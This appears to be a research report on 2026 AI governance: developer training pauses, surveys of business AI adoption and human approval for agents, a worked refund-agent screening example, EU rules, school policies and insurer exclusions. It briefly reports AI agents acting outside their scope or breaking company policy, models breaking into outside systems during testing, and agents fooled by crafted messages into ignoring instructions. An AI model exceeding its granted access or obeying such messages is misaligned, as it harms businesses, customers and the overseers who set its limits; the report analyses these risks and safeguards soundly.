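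Outsiders have not confirmed the November delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be turning to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic is now a listed company, and shareholders could sue over a false statement about its plans. Both are reasons to believe pretraining has stopped, but neither shows that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. Its embedded evaluators could check this by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with what its computers are now doing.

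Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The delay again coincided with several other pressures. On 19 November, Anthropic's shares had begun trading and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. A new Congress that might regulate AI was due to meet in January. A similar coincidence had occurred in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called on laboratories to slow or pause their research days after it had reportedly filed for its share offering.

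ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading isn't enough to isolate the effect of a single announcement, particularly so soon after a company's first sale of shares. But the rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will always push a developer to go faster.

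### Whether rivals followed and releases slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training within weeks of the July incidents. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capability on the day Anthropic announced its November delay. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, and neither has published a schedule that the other could match.

No comparable safety pause at Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) or DeepSeek appears to have become public. Hassabis endorsed pacing, and employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the open letter, but neither company has named a training run that it stopped. Anthropic kept its April freeze quiet for more than four months, so the absence of announcements is only weak evidence that the others didn't slow down. It does mean that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't count on them to do so.

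Customers would hardly have noticed the pauses. OpenAI held back Astra in August, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5 in August and had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 11 November. A pause in training usually affects products months later, so the September and November pauses may not affect releases until 2027.

ABC News reports that METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic might have moved even faster without the April freeze and the summer pauses, but it was still moving faster than in 2025.

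## Surveys of firms and experts

While OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026, more firms started using AI. Official surveys show use rising all year in the United States and doubling within a year in Britain. Some smaller commercial surveys, which are much less reliable, suggest that firms also grew warier of agents that act without human approval.

### How many firms use AI

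The best measure of adoption in the United States comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels that take turns so that each business reports every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 the bureau asked each business whether it had used artificial intelligence "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. The earlier question covered only the production of goods or services, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, so the older, much lower results are not comparable with the newer ones.

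*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the results. AI use rose from 17.3 per cent of businesses with employees in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The rise sped up, with 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to 3 May and 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks.

Two changes to the survey might have distorted these figures. The bureau draws a new sample every year, and the previous one ended on 26 July 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. The last estimate from the old sample was 21.5 per cent and the first from the new one was 21.8 per cent, so the switch doesn't explain the rise. In October, following a presidential order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI" and gave new examples. The next two estimates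 were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

Those two estimates come from panels that had last reported 12 weeks earlier, when their rates were 21.8 and 22.4 per cent. Each panel surveys roughly the same firms each time, although not every firm always answers. Both rates rose by about two and a half points over those 12 weeks, which began around the time OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. The news may have deterred some firms, but not enough to stop the overall rise.

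Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's averages for the six surveys to 4 October, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 per cent of those with one to four. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of workers employed by such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

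*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is based on a telephone survey of 3,503 British businesses between 7 January and 21 April. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32 per cent used AI, up from 16 per cent the year before. The first survey had a similar sample and ran from February to May 2025, according to Technopolis, which helped carry it out. The ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, found that 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12 per cent in September 2023. Only 10 per cent of the June 2026 users said they used AI extensively.

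Some other estimates are two or three times as high. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and with payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

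| Source | Who and what it counts | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees; any use in two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| British government department | Businesses with five or more employees | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | British businesses with ten or more employees; at least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
| Ramp | US businesses in its payment data; any payment for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
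| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' reports about firms in four countries | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries; regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

These differences make it easy to overstate adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to report that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the figure describes only the businesses in that data. Comparing it with an earlier Census figure would suggest a surge that did not happen.

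Few of the firms without AI seem to be holding back because of its risks. The ONS found earlier that the most common reasons for delay were difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and a lack of expertise. In June 2026, 41 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees reported no barriers to adopting AI. Firms cited regulation and employees' concerns less often than cost or a lack of expertise.

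### Human approval for agents' changes

The clearest sign of growing caution comes from the trade publication VentureBeat, which asks its readers and a panel whether their organizations let agents make some changes to live systems on the results of automated checks alone. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that in July, 75 per cent of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this or were building systems to allow it within a year. The figure fell to 56 per cent in August.

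In August, 56 per cent of respondents either allowed changes without human review (32 per cent) or were working towards it (24 per cent). Those that already allowed unreviewed changes did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 per cent in July to 42 per cent in August.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organizations with autonomous agents. Two random samples of that size would seldom differ by 19 points by chance. But VentureBeat's samples weren't random, because respondents chose to take part. The July and August groups were also separate, so the survey doesn't show that any particular firm changed its mind.

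The mix of respondents also changed, but one known change can't explain the drop. People with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44 per cent of the sample in July to 53 per cent in August. In both months they were more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed changes, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers alone, the share willing to allow unreviewed changes fell from 88 to 61 per cent.

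Other answers changed suspiciously fast. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 per cent in July to 59 per cent in August, and organizations seldom adopt new tools that quickly. In VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share that fully trusted automated checks nearly tripled between June and July. Among an earlier group of 157 enterprises, described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), about two thirds allowed or planned unreviewed changes, although that figure may include organizations without agents. That share would then have risen from about 66 per cent to 75 and fallen to 56 within a few months. At least part of this movement is probably due to differences in who answered.

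VentureBeat's data can't show what caused the rest. The August respondents answered after the July break-ins, which would be an obvious reason for caution. Their own bad experiences are a less obvious reason, since in the July survey, organizations whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed customers were the most likely to remove people from the process. That may be because organizations that automate more have more failures.

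Spending plans hardly changed between July and August. When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 31 per cent of respondents chose human review in July and 30 per cent in August. The share choosing safety and policy evaluation fell from 16 to 11 per cent. A real doubling in demand for human approval would eventually require more reviewers or fewer changes to review.

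### Agents that broke the rules

In a 2026 survey, the Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers, the executives in charge of company technology, for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. The survey covered Britain, the United States, France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 31 per cent of respondents overall and 53 per cent in Britain had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. The article doesn't give the fieldwork dates, the exact question or earlier figures for comparison.

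If Harris divided its sample evenly, it questioned about 86 people in Britain, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The British figure would still be well above the worldwide one. British firms may run worse agents, but they may instead run more of them or have stricter policies, which give agents more rules to break. Only 49 per cent of the British executives could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, so they may also have missed some cases.

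Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security software. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65 per cent of the enterprises. Only 29 per cent had seen measurable effects on the organization, while a further 35.6 per cent had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Those two figures add up to about 65 per cent, so near misses probably account for more than half of the headline figure.

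The EMA's 29 per cent is close to the Harris Poll's 31 per cent. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, but together they make it plausible that around three in ten large users of agents have had an incident with some consequence. Neither survey measures the rate of incidents per task or per agent, so a firm with one small mishap in a million actions counts the same as one with a serious failure every week.

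Such findings would help both sponsors sell their products. Sponsors therefore have reason to ask about alarming events, define them broadly and publicize the largest number, though that doesn't make the answers false. Neither survey, as reported, asked how often human employees broke the same policies, which would be the natural comparison for an insurer choosing between an agent and a clerk.

The respondents may also misjudge their own controls. In the EMA survey, 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 32.7 per cent gave agents the minimum access required for their work. Survey questions about whether a company governs AI well probably measure respondents' confidence more than the company's actual practice.

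### Slower adoption or more careful adoption

Adoption did not slow in 2026, and the share of firms using AI was climbing faster in the autumn than in the spring. Percentage growth may have been lower than before, but growth rates tend to fall as more firms adopt a technology. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a 68 per cent rise in the year to September 2025 under the older Census question. The rise under the newer question was 42 per cent in just under 11 months.

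VentureBeat's August figures suggest that firms became more careful, but the British government's survey points slightly the other way. Saxton (2026), in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't*, reports that the share of AI-using firms that check its output fell from 84 to 81 per cent. The samples included roughly 560 and 1,100 AI-using firms, so the three-point fall could easily be chance. The doubling of adoption had a larger effect. If the remaining AI-using firms check nothing, the share of all firms using AI without checking its output rose from about 2.6 to about 6.1 per cent, even though AI users were nearly as likely to check as before. The interviews ended in April, so they can't show any reaction to the summer's incidents.

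A firm can also tighten permissions while buying more AI. Suppose an insurer has one agent that pays small claims without approval, and a year later it has five agents but a clerk must approve every payment. VentureBeat would record the insurer as more cautious, the Census Bureau would count it as a user both times, and the agents' developer might earn five times as much. The Census Bureau would also still count a firm as a user if it halved its use of AI.

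Of these surveys, the EMA's comes closest to measuring postponement. It found that organizations had ended or indefinitely paused 30 per cent of their pilot projects with agents. Security was a major factor in 48.5 per cent of those cases, or about one in seven of all pilots. Some organizations are therefore holding back, but 46 per cent of respondents said that theirs were already extending agents across several departments. Stopping a pilot doesn't always remove the risk, because many of the abandoned agents had been given passwords and access to live systems that nobody had removed.

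Firms' stated plans vary in how well they predict what firms later do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use over the following months ranged from about 21 to 25 per cent. In the third quarter of 2023, however, businesses expected AI use to grow by over a quarter in six months, and it grew by only 14 per cent, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. The plans to remove human review reported in VentureBeat's surveys cannot be checked this way, because different people answer each time.

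### Expert opinion on the race

Surveys of adopters give almost no information about whether competition makes developers less careful. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts a related question. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

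Experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise on a scale of 1 to 5, assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the probability that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6 per cent. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

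The 95 per cent confidence interval for that average runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent. This reflects uncertainty about the panel's mean; individual experts' answers would have been more spread out. There was also little agreement about which risks mattered most. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent. Competitive dynamics was not among the top five.

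The experts thought that "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures would cut the probability of catastrophe from competition to 7 per cent, one of the largest reductions for any risk. They may consider competition relatively easy to restrain, or the reduction may be large only because their starting estimate was higher. They may also have had different measures in mind, since Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short.

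These probabilities are opinions, and they depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The study's funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis. The bank has less obvious reason to want alarming results than a company that sells tools to control agents.

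The experts agreed more about who should act. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median. For most risks, the experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible, and they gave governments and regulators similar ratings. They rated users and the public as moderately responsible at most. Saeri and colleagues argue that organizations that deploy AI would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. That argument is weaker for the incidents in the Harris and EMA surveys, where the firm running the agent sets its permissions and can switch it off.

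## How firms and schools screen uses of AI

A shop that screens AI by use case might let an agent answer questions about delivery times but not change a customer's address, even though the same model could do both.

### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop that gets 300 refund requests a day wants an agent to deal with them. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

The shop starts by naming the task and the people a mistake could hurt. "Handle complaints" is too vague to test, so it chooses "decide whether requests for up to $100 meet our refund policy, and pay those that do". The shop gets 240 such requests a day, averaging $40 each, and 200 of them are valid. Clerks still handle larger requests. A precise task is also safer. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) explains that an agent is more likely to overstep its limits when its instructions are vague or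 nobody has defined which actions it may take.

The shop then rates how bad each mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

| Mistake | Who loses | How much | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund that isn't due | Shop | About $40 | Seldom |
| Refusing a refund that is due | Customer | About $40 | Yes, if the customer appeals |
| Revealing a customer's personal details | Customer | Possibly a great deal | No |
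| Paying fraudsters who have learned to fool the agent | Shop | Thousands of dollars a day | Seldom |

The shop uses these ratings to set limits on the agent. It can read orders, delivery records and past refunds, but not card numbers or home addresses. It can return money only to the card that paid for the order, and only once per order. Valid requests come to about $8,000 a day, so the shop caps the agent's payments at $12,000 a day, after which clerks take over. If fraudsters find a phrase that makes the agent approve everything, the shop can lose no more than $12,000 before someone checks the accounts the next morning. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because a cleverly worded message might cause the agent to ignore an instruction.

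Before the agent goes live, the shop tests it on 600 of its past requests, 500 valid and 100 invalid. Experienced clerks first judge every request again, since the original decisions may contain mistakes. The agent wrongly refuses 15 of the valid requests (3 per cent) and wrongly pays 4 of the invalid ones (4 per cent). Because the test includes so few invalid requests, the true rate of wrong payments could easily be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. The shop also writes some hostile requests, because last year's customers weren't trying to fool an AI.

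The shop next considers human approval. A clerk takes ten minutes to review a request, which costs the shop $3, while the agent costs 30 cents per request. Clerks wrongly refuse 2 per cent of valid requests and wrongly pay 5 per cent of invalid ones. The shop could let the agent decide everything, or let it make payments but send each refusal to a clerk. The clerk would then review about 44 refusals a day, six of them wrong, and is assumed to correct five of the six and make no new mistakes.

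| Per day | Clerks decide everything | Agent decides everything | Agent pays, clerk reviews refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the decisions | $720 | $72 | $205 |
| Refunds the shop pays by mistake | $80 | $64 | $64 |
| Refunds that customers wrongly lose | $160 | $240 | $40 |

With the review, customers do better than they did with clerks alone, and the shop still saves most of its costs. But the review costs the shop $133 a day in wages and another $200 in refunds it would not otherwise have paid. A shop that considered only its own finances would skip the review unless it expected complaints or lost customers to cost more.

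A clerk who has agreed with the agent forty times in a row may stop reading the cases. The shop can test for this by slipping in a few with known answers. The shop also holds each payment for 24 hours and lets every customer whose request is refused reach a person, so that mistakes are easier to undo.

When the model changes, the shop runs its tests again, as the technology managers in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) advise. A new version can be better at most tasks but worse at handling refunds. If it wrongly refused 30 of the 500 valid requests, the shop would keep the old version, provided the developer still offered it. The shop also retests when the agent's instructions or the refund policy change.

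Finally, the shop decides in advance when to switch the agent off. A clerk checks 20 random payments a day, or 140 a week. If the agent performs as it did in the test, about one of those 140 will be a mistake, and five or more would occur by chance in less than one week in a hundred. The shop therefore switches the agent off if the clerk finds five mistakes in a week, or immediately if the agent reveals anyone's personal details.

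If the agent is switched off, five clerks have to work all day, every day, to do its work. Reviewing refusals and checking payments while it runs takes fewer than two. A shop that has dismissed the other clerks can't easily switch the agent off, much like the industries in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that get stuck with a harmful technology.

### Which steps the law requires

The best-known American guide to these steps is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It divides the work into four functions. "Map" means describing a use and its possible harms, "measure" means testing, and "manage" means acting on the results, which can include switching a system off. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three. NIST leaves each organization to decide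 how much risk to accept, so two shops could both follow the framework even if one capped refunds at $100 and the other at $10,000.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most detailed duties for customers haven't taken effect. The Act calls customers that use AI professionally "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what deployers of "high-risk" systems must do. The table compares these duties with the steps the shop took.

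| Step | NIST function | Closest duty in Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the task and who could be hurt | Map | None |
| Rate severity and reversibility | Map | None |
| Limit data and actions | Manage | Follow the provider's instructions; use relevant and representative input data |
| Test on the firm's own cases | Measure | None |
| Set human approval and a way to undo | Manage | Assign overseers with competence, training and authority |
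| Retest when the model changes | Measure | Monitor the system in operation |
| Stop if it fails | Manage | Suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities |

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and usually have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Another article requires some deployers, such as public bodies, to assess the effects on people's rights, which partly fills the gap in the first two rows. The missing test is a more serious gap, because a deployer can follow the provider's instructions exactly and never find out how the system performs on its own cases.

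These duties were to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. A system already in use by the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives an employer that wants to avoid the duties a reason to adopt a hiring system early, when a safety rule should encourage the opposite.

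Every deployer, whatever the level of risk, must already take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", but since July deployers have not had to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. According to Data Protection Report (2026), national authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though some countries may still have to set theirs up.

One rule in the same law depends on how AI is used. Since 2 December 2026, deployers may not use AI to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They may still use the same image generator for other, lawful purposes, even if it lacks the safeguards its provider should have built in.

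Refund agents aren't on the Act's high-risk list, so our shop would have almost no duties specific to AI even after 2027. Most of the shop's screening would remain voluntary in both Europe and the United States.

### What companies did in 2026

At Cisco, which makes networking equipment, one central team does the screening. In August the company launched MyAgent, an internal platform for the models, agents and company data it has authorized. Kell (2026), in *AI agents are going rogue*, reports that the executive in charge won't authorize any agents sold by outside vendors. Employees can build their own, but the central team has to approve each one. It had approved around 700 by mid-September. If it began when the platform launched, it approved about 20 or more each working day, which would have left little time for tests like the refund shop's unless most of the agents did very simple jobs.

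Intuit, a financial software company, logs every request to its AI system and every response. Its technology chief, Alex Balazs, told Kell that anyone relying on the model to do the right thing is "expecting too much" of the developers. Workday, which makes business software, keeps a central register of its AI agents and sells the same tool to customers. Logs and registers help a firm find out which agent paid a bad refund and how many others have the same permissions, but they don't prevent the refund.

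Companies also limit the damage agents can do by giving them narrower jobs. Security specialists quoted in Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) prefer several specialized agents to one with access to everything. The article cites a survey of 500 companies in which almost 60 per cent used even their most advanced agents only for simple, rules-based tasks. Plumb reported that firms had become less willing to let agents change live systems without review, which may be part of the same trend.

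Some firms might go further and choose a weaker model. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, told Business Standard that most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now. Screening of this kind could affect the race among developers by reducing the reward for having the most powerful model. The effect might be small, since the leading developers sell cheaper models too.

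The published results so far concern uptake. About 90,000 Cisco employees have access to MyAgent, and the company says half of them were using it daily within two weeks. None of the three companies appears to have published how many agents it rejected, or how often its agents made mistakes before and after the controls. Their executives may be right that central control makes agents safer, but without those figures a customer deciding whether to copy them can't check the claim.

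### Two school districts and two kinds of restriction

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI on 2 September 2026. New York City's policy distinguishes between uses. The table summarizes the rules in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* and the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

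| Use of AI | Rule for the 2026–27 school year |
|---|---|
| Generative AI for students up to eighth grade | Barred |
| Companion chatbots | Barred in every grade |
| Assistive technology for students with disabilities | Allowed in every grade |
| Five approved tools in high school classes | Allowed under supervision, for at most 50,000 students |
| Career courses in high school | Allowed under supervision |
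| Lesson planning by teachers | Allowed with approved tools |
| Grading, monitoring behaviour and deciding on promotion | Barred |

The ban on generative AI up to eighth grade covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the city's total. The high school pilots have tight limits. One tool, Edia, coaches students through math problems for 20 minutes a week, in class and not for homework.

The Los Angeles Unified School District blocked all generative AI tools on district laptops and tablets for about 378,000 students. According to K-12 Dive, the block applies while the district reviews how it uses AI in teaching and what safeguards it needs. Students aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools under supervision. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices, unless they sign in with a district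 account. The block therefore ended supervised use in class but does not prevent most unsupervised use at home, where students are probably more likely to let AI do the work.

Both districts banned ChatGPT around the start of 2023 and softened their position within months. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a draft policy, issued by New York in March 2026, that sorted uses into traffic-light categories. Almost all student use was yellow, meaning that each teacher had to decide. After parents protested, the schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". Screening each use is hard if the person deciding has no time or means to test the software. A single district-wide rule also has drawbacks. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University told Education Week (2026) that she sees a good case for turning off the most problematic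 AI features, but would prefer each school or community to set its own policy.

### AI that explains and AI that does the work

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, based the moratorium partly on a lack of evidence. He said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

In a November review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 used randomized trials or similar designs, but only 32 met the standard. Most of the new studies took place outside primary and secondary schools, and none of the 52 showed whether AI produces lasting gains in learning.

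Walker and colleagues separate AI that supports learning, for example by explaining a topic or giving feedback, from AI that produces the work. Students appear to learn more from the first use, although neither helps consistently. Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Rismanchian and colleagues' study of an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems written as text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. This suggests that some students had used AI to do their practice for them.

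Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates either generative AI or traditional resources to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those with AI knew more about the topic, immediately afterward and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better ones at the time, but lost that advantage when they later wrote without it. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who drafted with it may have differed from the rest to begin with.

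The line between explaining and doing the work is also hard to draw, because a chatbot that shows a worked answer does both. Cao and colleagues found that American college students learned more when AI gave them the answer and an explanation at once than when it began with hints. In an earlier trial, Turkish high school students did better with a tutor that withheld answers. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that an AI mathematics tutor in American middle schools improved results on practised material only if students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That rule seems to have mattered at least as much as the AI.

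This evidence fits New York's policy better than it fits a complete block. The city says it chose some of its pilot tools because students using them do their own thinking, and it supervises how the tools are used. For younger children, the case for waiting rests more on a lack of evidence than on proof of harm, because hardly any of the studies involved them. Teachers' use of AI for lesson planning may need closer scrutiny. When Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers in Turkey a general AI assistant, their students became less motivated, and test scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the assistant to produce materials, which they edited little.

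Neither district has arranged to learn much from its year of restriction. New York's approval process covers privacy and security, but not yet bias or whether a tool helps students learn. Any high school may apply for a pilot, and the city reviews applications one by one, so the schools that take part may be more enthusiastic or better equipped than the others. If more schools apply than it can admit, the city could choose among them by lottery and compare results at the schools it admits with results at those it turns away. The group advising on future policy is due to report in April 2027, before the school year ends.

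### What screening misses

A customer can't test for every flaw. Even if the refund agent had made no mistakes on 600 requests, its true error rate could have been as high as 1 in 200. Showing with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests would take about 30,000 test cases, or four months of the agent's work. Some failures also depend on conditions that a shop wouldn't think to test. An agent might behave well until a particular kind of message arrives or another company's agent starts negotiating with it.

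A customer's screening covers only its own risk, not the total across all customers. A $12,000 limit on daily losses is sensible for one shop. But if a thousand shops with that limit use the same model and one trick fools it everywhere, they can lose $12 million in a day. Each shop would still be right to think its own risk was small, and only the developer or a regulator could see the total.

A customer can approve a use of AI even when its tests detect harm to outsiders, such as the six people a day whom the refund agent would wrongly refuse. The shop may name the people a mistake could hurt and still give their losses less weight than its own.

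Screening also covers only the tools a firm knows about. A clerk who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account bypasses every limit the shop has set. Los Angeles has the same problem with students' own phones. Stricter rules can make the problem worse if the approved tools are slower or less capable than the ones people have at home. A shop can block websites on its own computers, but giving clerks an approved tool they want to use may do more good.

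Customers can't control the dangers that arise inside a developer before it releases a model. Balazs took some comfort in knowing that most incidents in which agents went rogue happened during testing. That may reassure Intuit, which wasn't using those models, but it would be less reassuring to Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models entered during one such test.

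## Cases of customers and insurers putting pressure on developers

A customer that can't fix a dangerous product can press the developer to fix it by threatening to buy less or buy elsewhere. In 2025 and 2026, a large bank, several insurers, the Pentagon and a consumer campaign publicly pressured technology companies. The Pentagon pushed hardest, but it wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

These cases became known because someone published a letter, filed a form, went to court or organized a protest. Most bargaining over safety probably happens in private contract talks. The public cases therefore help explain how pressure works, but they can't show how often it succeeds. Estimating that would require a random sample of negotiations, with a record of what each buyer asked for and got.

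### JPMorgan Chase's letter

In April 2025 Opet, the head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, addressed to the companies that supply the bank's software. Opet (2025) blamed "fierce competition" for products that companies rush out without proper security. The letter describes a race to the bottom among software companies in general, not only AI developers.

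Opet asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as launching new products, to ship products with safe settings on by default, and to give customers continuous evidence that their protections work instead of relying on yearly checks. Over the previous three years, security incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to cut some of them off from its systems.

One of the letter's examples is an AI service that organizes people's calendars. The service needs to read the bank's email, so the email system gives it a token, a kind of digital key. An attacker who steals the token from the calendar company can read the bank's email without breaking into the bank. AI agents often need many such keys, and Opet warned that the growing use of agents was spreading the problem.

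The letter names no supplier, sets no deadline and mentions no contract that the bank would cancel. But Opet urged other customers to reject this way of connecting systems until suppliers offered something better. If they had, suppliers would have risked losing far more money than one bank's business was worth.

SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* called the letter one of the most talked-about moments of that year's RSA Conference, a large security event. Shashoua (2025), in *Third-Party Risk Alarm*, was still writing about the reaction in August. But no supplier appears to have publicly credited the letter for a change. Even if one had, its own security breaches or another customer's complaints might have explained the change just as well. JPMorgan may have achieved more in private, by writing its demands into contracts as they came up for renewal.

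The main demand, that suppliers give security as much weight as new features, is also hard to check. Any supplier can agree to it, and a customer can't easily prove that the supplier isn't doing it. A customer could more easily hold a supplier to a promise that its access tokens expire after an hour, or that it will tell customers about a break-in within a day.

### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers can put pressure on AI companies indirectly, by refusing to cover their customers' losses from AI. Many businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the business injures someone, damages property or, for example, libels a competitor. Most insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional forms that exclude losses from generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, excludes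 all three kinds of harm (Carrier Management, 2026), so a shop with this form in its policy would have to pay the damages itself if its chatbot libelled a competitor.

Insurers had asked Verisk for help with this risk, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms. Her firm warns that some insurers go further and refuse to pay whenever the use or development of AI is involved. Lawyers who advise on insurance disputes have a commercial reason to alarm businesses about gaps in cover. None of these accounts gives the share of policies that now exclude AI. A business that loses this cover may still have some under another policy. For example, cyber insurance may pay for some losses involving AI (Jones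 Day, 2026).

When an insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the firm using the AI is affected first. It has to bear losses it used to leave to its insurer, which gives it a reason to wait or to screen its uses of AI more strictly. But exclusions are a crude way to encourage caution, because if the firm can't afford to pay, the person it harmed gets less than before.

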